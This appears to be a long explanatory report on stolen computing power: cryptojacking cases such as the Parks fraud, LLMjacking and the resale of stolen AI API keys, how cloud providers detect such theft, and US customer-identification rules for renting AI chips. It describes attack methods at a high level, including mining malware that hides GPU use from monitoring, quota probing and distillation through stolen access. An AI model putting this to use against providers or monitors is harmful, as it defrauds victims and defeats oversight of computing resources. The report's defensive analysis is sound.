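CrowdStrike estimates that Sality's operator stole at least $150,000 in eight years with a program that redirected victims' cryptocurrency payments. In the middle case, 15,000 PCs would deliver as much computing power as about six H100s, worth some $75,000 a year at the cheapest marketplace price. Two years of computing would have been worth as much as eight years of this theft, yet CrowdStrike's history of the botnet mentions no sale of computing power. Perhaps the operator never thought of selling it or could find no buyers. A more likely explanation is that the middle case overestimates these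 machines, since PCs that still carry such an old infection probably seldom have modern graphics cards.

### Patching and exposed servers

Fixing the flaw a botnet spreads through can do more than seizing its servers, especially when a few companies can fix it for everyone. KimWolf spread through a weakness in the services that resell home internet addresses. After the start-up Synthient published the weakness in January 2026, dozens of these services patched their networks, and the owners of the television boxes did not have to do anything. The patches helped break KimWolf into much smaller pieces, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). However, Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March that several new botnets had copied KimWolf's way of spreading and were competing for the remaining vulnerable devices.

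Patching by owners does not help when the manufacturer is responsible for the infection. In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes. Google concluded that the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong had put the malware on the boxes, so each one joined the botnet when its buyer first switched it on. Google took down the controlling servers, cut its ties with Videostrong and closed the gap in its own checks. The boxes had earned money through advertising fraud and reselling internet addresses. Their combined computing power would have matched only about ten H100s.

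Exposed AI servers should be easier to protect, because companies and developers run most of them and can change the settings. The Hacker News notes that teams tend to set these tools up quickly and put them behind a firewall late. Requiring a login and blocking access from the open internet would remove many of NadMesh's targets. Keeping powerful cloud keys off the servers would make the remaining targets less valuable. Morag also recommends tracking where each AI key is used, so that its owner can spot a stranger using it.

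Stolen keys also outlast the botnet that collected them. If police seized NadMesh's controller, its operator would lose the infected servers but could still use any key copied elsewhere until the key's owner or the cloud provider cancelled it. After cleaning an infected server, the server's owner therefore has to replace every key stored on it.

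## The Parks fraud and mining on other people's cloud accounts

Thieves were making money from other people's cloud accounts long before NadMesh, mostly by mining cryptocurrency. A mining computer repeatedly guesses the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and its owner earns coins roughly in proportion to the number of guesses. Cryptojacking is mining on someone else's computers without permission. It often leaves better records than other thefts of computing power, because cloud providers meter their machines and investigators can sometimes trace the coins.

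### The Parks case

From January to August 2021, Charles O. Parks III of Omaha, Nebraska, obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers without paying and used it to mine nearly $1 million in Ether, Litecoin and Monero. Parks used accounts he had opened himself rather than hijacking other people's. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, reports that he opened many accounts under various names and through his companies, including MultiMillionaire LLC. Prosecutors did not name the providers, but their descriptions fit Amazon, which lost $2.5 million, and Microsoft, which lost more than $969,000, according to Data Center Dynamics.

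The same office's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) says that Parks persuaded the providers to raise his service levels and postpone his bills. The higher levels gave him access to graphics chips, according to SecurityWeek's *Cryptojacker Arrested, Charged for Defrauding Cloud Providers of $3.5 Million*. Prosecutors wrote in the indictment that he launched tens of thousands of virtual machines with these chips. A virtual machine is a share of a server that a customer rents as if it were a separate computer.

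The providers asked Parks about his usage and growing debts, and he falsely told one of them that he was building an online training company for 10,000 students. One provider twice suspended an account of his for non-payment and fraud, but each time he was using a new one within a day, according to Reddick, in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*. He had five accounts there. If the provider had tied all five to one verified person, the first suspension might have ended the scheme. This is an argument for legal identity checks on cloud customers.

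Authorities arrested Parks in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the mining stopped. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case*. On 15 August 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz.

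### The same money in H100s

At the rental price used so far, $3.5 million would pay for

3,500,000 ÷ 2.95 ≈ 1.2 million H100-hours

or about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. At $2.50 an hour it would pay for 2 × 10^24. Either amount is more than three times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

These figures overstate how much computing power Parks had, because the $3.5 million values the services at the providers' own, higher prices. At Amazon's $5.97 an hour and Microsoft's $6.98, the two companies' losses would buy about 560,000 H100-hours, or 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is equivalent to running fewer than 100 chips continuously for eight months.

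Parks also used older hardware, since the H100 came out in 2022. In 2021 Amazon charged about $3 an hour for a V100, a common data-centre chip with an eighth of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. If he had spent everything on V100s, he would have had about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. That was still a large amount when the best-known language model was GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens and so took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

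However, he could not have trained two thirds of a GPT-3. Some of the money went on storage, and some probably went on ordinary processors, which are better than graphics chips for mining Monero. His machines were also spread across two companies and several accounts, so he could not have put them all on one fast network, and each suspension would have interrupted a training run.

### Accounts that belonged to someone else

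Other miners have broken into the accounts of paying customers. Ukrainian police arrested a 29-year-old man in Mykolaiv on 9 January 2024 on suspicion of mining nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency over two years, according to OCCRP's *Ukrainian Police Arrest Cryptojacking Hacker* (2024). Police say he began in 2021, got into 1,500 accounts at a subsidiary of a large e-commerce company and used more than a million virtual machines, according to The Record's *Ukrainian arrested for infecting US cloud provider with cryptomining malware*. That is about $2 mined per machine, so most must have been small or short-lived. The cloud provider took the matter to Europol, the EU's police agency, in January 2023, a year before the arrest.

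In another Ukrainian case, ITC.ua reports that a man from Poltava got into more than 5,000 customers' accounts at a hosting company. Police estimate the losses at $4.5 million. A thief may not need to break in. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Minnesota, Joshua Armbrust left his job at the payments company Digital River in February 2020 and mined on its cloud accounts from that December until May 2021.

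A single hijacked account can also run up a large bill. In autumn 2024, intruders took over an administrator's account in a Microsoft cloud test environment belonging to USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency. FedScoop's *Even the US government can fall victim to cryptojacking* puts the charges at about $500,000. The agency, which had not been monitoring its cloud security alerts continuously, learned of the breach from Microsoft. At Microsoft's H100 price, $500,000 would pay for about 72,000 chip-hours, well over the 42,000 needed to train INTELLECT-1. But an aid agency's test account probably had no quota for H100s.

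AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025, in which miners were running within 10 minutes of the intruder's first access to a customer's account. The intruder set up 14 groups of machines and configured each to grow from 20 machines to up to 999, or almost 14,000 in total. The real limit was the customer's quota, which the intruder had checked beforehand. The intruder requested ordinary servers for some groups and AI chips for others, though none newer than the A100, the H100's predecessor.

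### Where the $53 estimate comes from

The most quoted figure about cryptojacking is that each dollar the attacker mines costs the victim $53. Hindustan Times' *Crypto-miners are quietly colonising computers* (2026) repeats it and also reports a 20 percent rise in cases during 2025. The estimate comes from the cloud security firm Sysdig (2022) and is based on one group, TeamTNT, which may have been one man in Germany.

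Lang (2022), in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, explains the method. Sysdig's researchers traced about 40 Monero coins to TeamTNT's digital wallets, worth some $8,100 at the price of April 2022. They then tested how much it cost to mine Monero on rented Amazon machines and found a median of about $11,000 per coin. At that rate the coins would have cost roughly $430,000 to mine, and

430,000 ÷ 8,100 ≈ 53

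The researchers' ratio compares the price of Monero with the rent of ordinary processors, so it would halve if Monero doubled in value. They did not add up any victims' bills, and the ratio assumes that victims pay extra for every hour of mining. TeamTNT often took over servers that victims were already renting, and those victims may have noticed slower machines but little change in their bills.

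Parks's ratio was far lower, at about $3.60 of computing for each dollar mined. He had graphics chips, which most cloud machines lack, and could use them to mine Ether when it was valuable. His ratio implies a bill of about $7 million for the $2 million from Mykolaiv, while Sysdig's implies $106 million. A thief's earnings are therefore a poor guide to how much computing was stolen.

An honest miner would lose money at either ratio and would never spend $11,000 to mine a coin worth $200. Thieves do not pay for the computing, so once they have an account, even very wasteful mining is profitable. They still have to find accounts, replace the ones they lose, and risk prison. The victim or the provider pays for the computing. The provider may lose less than the unpaid bill if the machines would otherwise have been idle, but AI chips were so scarce in 2026 that a stolen hour on them probably displaced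 a paying customer.

Someone training a model on stolen chips would waste much less, because an H100 does the same arithmetic whoever pays for it. But the type of machine matters a great deal. A cloud server with 16 virtual processors rents for roughly 60 cents an hour and peaks at about 10^12 FLOP/s, so it provides about a hundredth as much arithmetic per dollar as an H100 at Amazon's price. If TeamTNT's $430,000 of computing all came from such servers, it would amount to only about 10^21 FLOP, which one H100 could do in a month. Even the botnet described in Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* would match only three or four H100s at peak if it consisted of servers like these.

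### What a provider can see

A cloud provider can notice a theft without looking inside a customer's machines. It charges for those machines, so it already knows how many each account is running, of what type and for how long. Quotas cap an account's growth, and a sudden jump from a few small servers to hundreds of expensive ones stands out. In Parks's case, the unpaid balance was another warning sign.

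Amazon's security service, GuardDuty, looked for other signs in November 2025. It flagged logins from unusual places, commands that the account's owner did not normally give, and connections to known mining addresses. Engineers then saw the same pattern in several customers' accounts and realised it was one campaign. The Hacker News (2025) gives 2 November as both the date the campaign started and the date Amazon first detected it. The campaign may have begun earlier, but probably not by much, since the attackers created the package containing their mining software only on 29 October.

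Detection alone does not stop the mining. Amazon alerted its customers, but it treats misuse of a valid login as largely their responsibility, and they must switch on GuardDuty to receive its warnings. TechRadar's *AWS systems targeted by crypto mining scam using hijacked IAM credentials* reports that Amazon has since dealt with the campaign. Amazon's published account does not give the number of victims, their losses or how long the miners ran.

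The delay matters because a thief gets more computing every hour it lasts. The next table assumes that the thief controls an account with a quota for 325 H100s, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, and uses Amazon's price.

| Time before someone stops it | Bill | FLOP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1,900 | 4.5 × 10^20 | 16 times the fine-tuning job priced earlier |
| 1 day | $47,000 | 1.1 × 10^22 | A third of Pluralis-8B |
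| 1 week | $330,000 | 7.6 × 10^22 | Slightly more than INTELLECT-1 |
| 30 days | $1.4 million | 3.3 × 10^23 | Two thirds of Covenant-72B |
| 90 days | $4.2 million | 9.8 × 10^23 | The 10^24 run |

A customer who checks only the monthly bill could lose enough computing for a serious training run before noticing the theft. One who responds to an alert the same day would lose much less, though still enough for a good deal of fine-tuning. Accounts with quotas large enough to allow such losses mostly belong to companies that already watch their spending on AI chips closely.

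Theft of computing power is harder to detect on machines that the victim owns or rents around the clock, because the bill is the same whether they are idle or mining. The victim has to monitor how busy the machines are instead. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes a common tool for this, which reads each chip's temperature, memory use, power consumption and utilisation. Researchers found that nearly 300 organisations had left the tool open to the internet on servers with more than 12,000 graphics chips in total. A flaw also let strangers crash the tool, which would have left the owners unable to see what their chips were doing.

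An intruder can also falsify the readings. In November 2026 the security firm Elastic found mining software that hid its use of graphics chips from the victim's monitoring, according to The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026). Owners therefore need at least one measurement from outside the machine, such as the rack's power draw or the network's traffic records. An H100 uses up to 700 watts at full load and far less when idle, so a supposedly idle server that draws several kilowatts needs an explanation. Regulators would face the same problem if they relied on usage reports from the chips themselves.

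### Whether mining is a fair guide to AI work

Mining, like generating text with a small model, needs no fast links between machines and can be interrupted with little loss. If a provider shuts it down after ten minutes, the thief keeps the money already earned. Training has neither advantage, so the sums in these cases are better evidence of how much inference a thief could run than of how large a model a thief could train.

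Mining may also be easier to detect than AI work. Akamai's *Cryptominers’ Anatomy* describes typical miners as noisy, and the company could identify their traffic to public mining services across whole industries. A stolen cluster training a model would not trigger the same alarms, because it would contact no mining service and would run much the same software as lawful customers. Billing, unusual logins and any request for a higher quota could still reveal it.

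Criminals sometimes seek out good graphics cards. Microsoft found a campaign, active since at least March 2026, that targeted home users likely to own powerful cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft warns GPU mining malware is being spread to users*. The earlier estimate for 100,000 infected PCs assumed that a quarter had a usable card. If all of them did, the middle case would rise from 38 H100s to about 150, but an operator who chose victims that carefully would probably have far fewer machines.

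Yet intruders who reach suitable hardware still tend to mine with it. The cloud security firm Wiz describes attackers who took over clusters running Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many machines, and used them to mine. Microsoft's Gund and Maniath (2026) also found cryptomining among the attacks on AI systems they examined in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*. Help Net Security's *Unpatched GeoVision camera software gave cryptojackers a side door into 13 organizations* (2026) reports that intruders put mining software on machines at 13 organisations in November 2026, and that investigators found no evidence that they had sold the access or used it for anything else.

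Thieves probably mine cryptocurrency rather than train models because coins are easy to sell, while a half-trained model is worth nothing and they would have to find a buyer for a finished one. But mining on graphics chips pays less than it did for Parks, because Ether's developers ended mining in September 2022. Thieves now have more reason to use stolen accounts for something else, and many resell access to AI models.

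## Stolen access to AI models in 2026

LLMjacking is the use of stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. The credentials are usually a company's cloud login or an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. A working key gives the thief immediate use of a leading model, whereas mining cryptocurrency on someone else's machines takes weeks or months to make much money. The victim's bill can reach six figures within a day.

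The security firm Sysdig says it coined the word "LLMjacking" in May 2024, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* Sysdig had found thieves trying to reach Anthropic's Claude models with stolen cloud credentials. It estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024).

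The practice grew quickly in 2026. According to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, Jamie Collier of Google's Threat Intelligence Group told journalists that the group had seen only a few incidents at the start of the year, but that an organised trade had since emerged. Stealing access lets criminals avoid the cost of the best models and of fast chips, which, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the group named in September as one of the main obstacles for criminals who want to use AI.

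### How quickly the bills rise

The most detailed findings come from Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which the Threat Intelligence Group published on 2 November with Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins for other companies. Mandiant had responded to several cases during the year, at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Charges in some cases passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some companies they reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thief's access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. One thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*. (A call is one request and its answer.)

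That bill rose by about $125,000 an hour. Parks's mining fraud cost his cloud providers about $14,000 a day.

| Victim | Duration | Calls | Charges | Charges per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company in Google's November report | Under 8 hours | Over 500,000 | Nearly $1 million | About $125,000 |
| Polish taxi-dispatch firm, July | 90 minutes | 1,041,183 | $13,946 | $9,300 |
| Google Cloud user, February | Up to 2 days | Unknown | $82,314 | At least $1,700 |
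| METR, from March | 3 weeks | Unknown | About $600,000 | $1,200 |

The taxi firm described its case in a forum post, *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026). The February figure also comes from a user's post, quoted in The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026). That user normally spent $180 a month. No outside investigation has backed either claim, but both are consistent with what Mandiant found at larger companies.

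The number of calls is a poor guide to the cost. The taxi firm's calls cost an average of 1.3 cents each, although about a third of them failed. The calls in Google's case cost nearly $2 each, presumably because the thief chose expensive models and sent them long texts. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that a botnet made "millions" of calls, which could therefore have cost anywhere from tens of thousands of dollars to several million. The botnet had used leaked credentials for about 24 hours before someone revoked them.

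The longest theft in the table happened at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR (2026) says its staff took three weeks to notice, partly because they often run very large tests, so heavy use and error messages from overloaded services looked normal. The internal dashboard also did not show all users the requests that the AI company had refused because of the volume. METR was using free credits from the AI company, so there was no growing debt to alert anyone. The $600,000 is what the credits would have cost at ordinary prices, and METR did not lose that money.

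### The resale market

Some thieves use the models themselves, but many sell the access. Google found that one group breaks into companies while another collects the stolen access and resells it to subscribers. One resale service charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models. A comparable lawful subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google believes the service can make a profit only by using stolen keys. One thief supplying it with keys cost a single victim nearly $1 million in eight hours. The service would need to sell almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much.

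Other sellers offer discounts of up to 97 percent, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting. At that discount, a $200 subscription would cost $6. Some sellers instead charge from 10 cents to $25 per million tokens, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*. Techzine reports discounts of 40 to 60 percent for the first large campaign of this kind.

These discounts show how much of the stolen value reaches the thief. At 97 percent off, $1 million of model use sells for $30,000, so the victim loses $33 for each dollar the seller earns. At 40 to 60 percent off, the victim loses $1.70 to $2.50. Parks's mining cost his providers about $3.60 for each dollar mined, and Sysdig estimated $53 for another group. Reselling model access is therefore often less wasteful than mining. Google expects criminals to favour resale over mining because it brings in money quickly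 while the victim pays the bill.

The service is unreliable, however. The $60 plan has had several outages, probably because victims discovered the thefts and revoked their keys. Some sellers promise a free replacement if an AI company blocks the account, which suggests that blocking is fairly common. An operator therefore needs a steady supply of new keys, much as a botnet operator needs newly infected machines. Thieves collect keys with botnets such as NadMesh, and now also with AI agents. In one case from the second quarter of 2026, an intruder's agents gathered thousands of credentials in less than six hours. Google also found a criminal's server holding more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services.

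Demand for stolen access appears to be growing faster than supply. The average price of an AI account on the criminal forums that Google monitors more than doubled in 2026, even though the number of sellers rose sharply, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. Collier said that buyers pay little for a private person's account and much more for a company's.

### What $1 million of stolen use is worth in chips

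At the rental price used so far, $1 million would pay for

1,000,000 ÷ 2.95 ≈ 339,000 H100-hours

or about 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, almost exactly the compute used to train Covenant-72B. At Amazon's price of $5.97 an hour, it would pay for about half as much.

The thief in Google's case had far less computing power than this. Using 339,000 chip-hours in eight hours would take more than 42,000 H100s running at once. The price of a call covers much more than chip time, including the cost of developing the model and the company's profit.

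A rough estimate of the actual computing needs two assumptions, because the leading AI companies do not publish the sizes of their closed models. Suppose that the average price was $10 per million tokens and that the model had 100 billion active parameters. The thief would then have used 100 billion tokens, or 200,000 per call, which is plausible for programming agents that reread long files. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this comes to

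2 × (100 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 2 × 10^22 FLOP

or about 14,000 H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation. Chips serving a model are usually less efficient. At 10 percent utilisation the same work would take 57,000 hours, still only a sixth of what $1 million would rent. Either assumption could be wrong by several times, but the bill clearly overstates the amount of computing stolen.

The thief could not have used those chips for training in any case. An API accepts text and returns text. The AI company's software runs on the chips, so the customer cannot load a different model or a training program, or see the model's parameters. Some companies sell fine-tuning through an API, but they keep the resulting model on their own servers, and the thief loses access to it when the key stops working.

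A thief can still use the answers as training material for another model, a technique called distillation. Google has seen campaigns of more than 100 million prompts aimed at extracting its models' abilities, according to Techzine, although it does not follow that the people behind them used stolen accounts. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, 100 million answers would make 200 billion tokens. That is well under 1 percent of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it could not replace the original training. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4-Pro on all of it would take

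6 × (49 × 10^9) × (200 × 10^9) ≈ 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP

or 42,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $124,000 to rent. A group could improve an open-weight model considerably in this way, but it would have to get the chips from somewhere else.

### Intruders who ran their own AI systems

A different kind of theft gives the intruder use of the chips themselves. Mandiant investigated a case from April 2026 in which an intruder used a developer's leaked access token to enter a company's Google Cloud account and built an AI system there at the company's expense. ITmedia reports that the intruder switched on Google's AI service for businesses, installed software for running AI agents and made the system reachable from outside. The intruder also set up a program that searched the company's data and passed the results to a model.

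The intruder then asked for a larger quota of Nvidia RTX 6000 graphics chips and ran several large machines, each with 48 virtual processors. Quotas can limit such thefts, as the victim's did in Amazon's 2025 mining case. ITmedia does not report the number of chips, the bill, the duration or whether Google granted the request.

The amount of computing was probably modest. If the chip was Nvidia's current RTX PRO 6000, which has about half the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, ten of them running for a month would provide the equivalent of 3,600 H100-hours, or 5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is a twelfth of the compute used to train INTELLECT-1. But each chip has 96 gigabytes of memory, enough to run or fine-tune a useful open-weight model, and the intruder could choose any software. An intruder with the same control over a company that rents hundreds of linked H100s could use them for a substantial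 training run until someone noticed.

A suspected Chinese espionage group also installed an open-weight model in cloud environments it had broken into, according to Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. The group has targeted medical, academic and military research organisations in North America, and some of its earlier break-ins went undetected for more than a year. An intruder who used a single server with eight H100s for a year could perform about 10^23 FLOP, more than was needed to train INTELLECT-1, though there is no evidence that this group used anything close to that much. Ticong notes that research organisations already use a lot of computing, so extra AI work may be easy to overlook. METR had the same difficulty because of its heavy use of models.

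Some victims own their hardware, so they have no metered bill to check. In June, Sysdig described someone using another party's internet-exposed model server to power an automated attack tool, according to IT Brew. The tool was still in testing, and Sysdig saw no attack on anyone else. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's group, expects more such theft as companies move customised models from rented clouds to their own servers.

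### Caps, short-lived keys and quotas

A spending cap stops service when charges reach a set amount, while a budget alert only sends a warning. Google recommends both, but cloud customers receive alerts only if they set them up, according to ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*. A cap works best for small customers with steady bills. The user who normally spent $180 a month could have set a cap of $500 and avoided more than 99 percent of the $82,314 in charges.

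Large companies are harder to protect because a spending cap has to exceed their legitimate spending in their busiest month. If a company's cap is $2 million a month, a thief can run up several hundred thousand dollars in model charges without reaching it. A cap can also shut down the customer's own service. A taxi firm's dispatch system, for example, might stop working. Alerts avoid this problem, but they have to arrive quickly. If billing data reached the company four hours late, a theft at $125,000 an hour would have cost $500,000 before the first warning.

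METR could not set a limit on the stolen key because the AI company did not offer limits for that type of key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and now watches its keys for unusual use. Other customers may have no reason to watch their AI bills. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's AI services were off until the intruder turned them on. Google therefore advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a serious security event, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

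Limits on calls per minute slow a theft even if nobody notices it. Thieves can send requests very fast, and Shivam (2026) reports a case from CrowdStrike with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. The taxi firm's traffic appears to have reached a limit, which would explain the failed calls, but it still cost $13,946.

Short-lived keys reduce the damage from a theft that nobody notices. If METR's key had expired after a day, and the thief had used it at the same average rate, the loss would have been about $29,000 instead of $600,000. Short-lived keys help less against a very fast thief, who could run up $125,000 in an hour. They also fail if the thief can get the next key. METR's intruder had lasting access to the machine that held the key, so the intruder could probably have taken daily replacements from it too.

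The most useful control on stolen computing power is the approval of quota increases, because the provider can refuse a request before the computing starts. Lojo (2026), in *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk*, advises firms that manage cloud accounts for others to review automated requests for more capacity. However, an established customer's request looks more trustworthy than a stranger's, and an intruder who controls the account may be able to answer questions sent to it. The provider could instead phone a contact already on file, though this would not stop a thief who stays within the customer's existing quota.

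### When the account is a real customer's

AI companies monitor their models for misuse and close the accounts they catch. This monitoring works best when the requests themselves are suspicious, such as requests for help with malicious software. Much of what buyers of stolen access want, such as ordinary programming, may look the same as the victim's own work. Infor.pl explains that the provider treats a thief's calls as normal use and bills the victim for them.

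The taxi firm's experience suggests that a company may not act consistently even when it spots a problem. The firm says that Google's trust and safety staff flagged its project, while a separate billing review found no evidence of abuse. Providers may also look less hard for abuse when a customer bears the loss. Parks left the cloud companies with unpaid debts, but when a customer's key is stolen, the provider can bill a business that is able to pay.

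Providers can also search for leaked keys before thieves use them. In February, the firm Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google keys in the public code of websites, and Google said it had begun blocking leaked keys from accessing its Gemini models. Blocking protects only customers whose leaked keys Google can find.

An AI company cannot monitor an intruder who runs its open-weight model on chips the victim rents from a cloud provider. The requests never reach the company, so only the victim or the cloud provider can notice the activity.

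Identity checks are least effective against stolen accounts. They could make it harder for a fraudster like Parks to open one account after another under different names. But the owner of a hijacked account has already passed the check, and the thief gets that verified status along with the owner's payment record and quotas. This may be partly why criminals pay more for company accounts.

AI companies can strengthen a check by confirming who is using the account each time. OpenAI has a programme that gives security specialists access to its most capable and least restricted models for cybersecurity. In April, it announced that members would have to log in with passkeys or physical security keys. Both tie the login to a device, so a stolen password is no longer enough. But software usually calls a model with an API key, which involves no login. A stolen key to a less restricted model would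 be more dangerous than an ordinary stolen key. METR keeps credentials for such models apart from its general keys, and the key that the thief used for three weeks gave access only to public models.

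## Two United States rules on who may rent AI chips

Providers adopted most of the identity checks described so far voluntarily, mainly to make sure they get paid. The US Commerce Department has twice written rules that would legally require such checks. It proposed the first, on identifying foreign cloud customers, in January 2024 and appears never to have finalized it. The second took effect on 19 November 2026 and limits how much computing power companies from China and certain other countries can rent outside the United States.

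### Banks as the model

In 2023 the policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a scheme for AI based on the "know your customer" (KYC) rules that banks follow. The government would work with industry to set a threshold of computing power high enough to cover only the developers of frontier models, and would revise it as the technology changed. Cloud providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records on them and report any that seemed high-risk. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to develop the expertise to run the scheme, and to persuade other countries to adopt it so that customers could not avoid the rules by going abroad.

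They saw an advantage in controls on chip rentals over controls on chip sales. A cloud provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut it off at any time, whereas a seller has little control over a chip once it has shipped.

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim, Egan and others, gave providers a larger part. They would protect AI systems from theft, keep records for the government, verify what customers said about their activities and, in some cases, enforce the rules by ending access. Much of this would rely on information that providers already collect for billing. A provider that rents out 325 H100s for 90 days knows, without looking at the customer's data, that the customer can have performed at most

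325 × (9.9 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

At normal utilisation, the total would be nearer 10^24. Billing records alone do not show whether the customer was training a model, running one or forecasting the weather.

### The 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, based its proposal on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to deal with hackers who rented American servers for an attack and then quickly moved to new ones. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which introduces the proposal, adds that foreign resellers of American cloud services might not record who their customers were. The second order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, extended the plan to resellers and to foreigners who train large AI models.

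The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computers on which customers can run their own software. A provider would first have to find out whether a new customer was a US person, according to the full text in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a page in AGORA's database of AI laws. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone located in the country.

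Everyone else would have to give the provider a name, an address, the places where they would use the service, the source of payment, an email address and a phone number. A company would also have to name anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25 percent of it. The provider would verify this information, from documents or by other means, before opening the account. It would also log the IP address and time of each visit, and keep all of these records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

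Foreign resellers would have to run the same checks. If a reseller failed to fix its faults, the American provider would have 30 days to end the relationship. Providers would also report to the department each year how many foreign accounts they could not verify and when they planned to close them.

Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the proposal set no minimum size. A student in Kenya wanting a free trial of one small server would have had to prove who she was. An American company ordering $4 million of H100s would have been exempt once the provider confirmed its nationality. Charles Parks, the fraudster from Nebraska, would also have counted as a US person. The nationality check might have exposed some of the names he used, but the provider that kept suspending him would have had no duty to connect his five accounts.

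Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained certain large models. Within 15 days of learning of a deal, they would have to report the customer's identity, the expected number of operations, the dates, the type of chip and the security around the finished model. The department was to define later which models were powerful enough to help with cyberattacks. Biden's order had set an interim level of 10^26 FLOP, far more than a small group could afford.

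The department could also ban accounts for particular foreigners or whole countries that it linked to cyberattacks. Providers would have at least 180 days to comply, long enough to finish two 90-day training runs.

*Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (Bureau of Industry and Security, January 2024) set 29 April as the deadline for comments. A March 2025 copy of AGORA still listed the rule as unfinished, and no final version seems to have followed. By March 2025, Trump had revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reports on training and for most of the duties on resellers. The requirement to identify direct foreign customers rested on Trump's own 2021 order, so it kept its legal basis.

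### Objections to the proposal

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected to the proposal on grounds of privacy law. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when a company that offers computing to the public may give customers' records to the government, and an executive order cannot override a statute. This is a bigger problem for the training reports, which would go to the department automatically, than for identity records, which would normally stay with the provider until investigators requested them. The bureau had already answered comments about European and Californian privacy law, saying that those laws either did not protect the information it wanted or contained exemptions that applied.

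Others doubted that the rule would work. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued this in 2024, and some companies had told the bureau in 2021 that skilled hackers would get round any identity check. They are probably right about the most skilled hackers. But the same consultation found that providers normally required only an email address and a means of payment. A stricter check would at least have slowed down Parks, who replaced suspended accounts within a day.

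Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology advised the department to start with identification alone. That seems sensible, since identification avoids most of the conflict with privacy law and does not require defining a dangerous model. Training reports are also harder for providers to produce. A provider would have to report a training run only if it had "knowledge" of the run, which in export law includes awareness of a high probability. Providers seldom know what customers are doing with rented chips unless the customers tell them.

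For that reason, the i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own statements about their AI work. A dishonest customer would lie, but the provider could still compare the statement with its billing records and question a customer who claimed to be running a website but was renting 325 H100s.

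In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued against identity rules across the AI industry. Its main evidence comes from American banks, which must report every cash transaction above $10,000. In one year the system cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports on customers, but only 275 investigations by the IRS, the tax authority. Some customers have long avoided reports by splitting their deposits into smaller sums. Cato expects AI users to spread their work over several accounts and providers in the same way, or to run open-weight models on their own machines.

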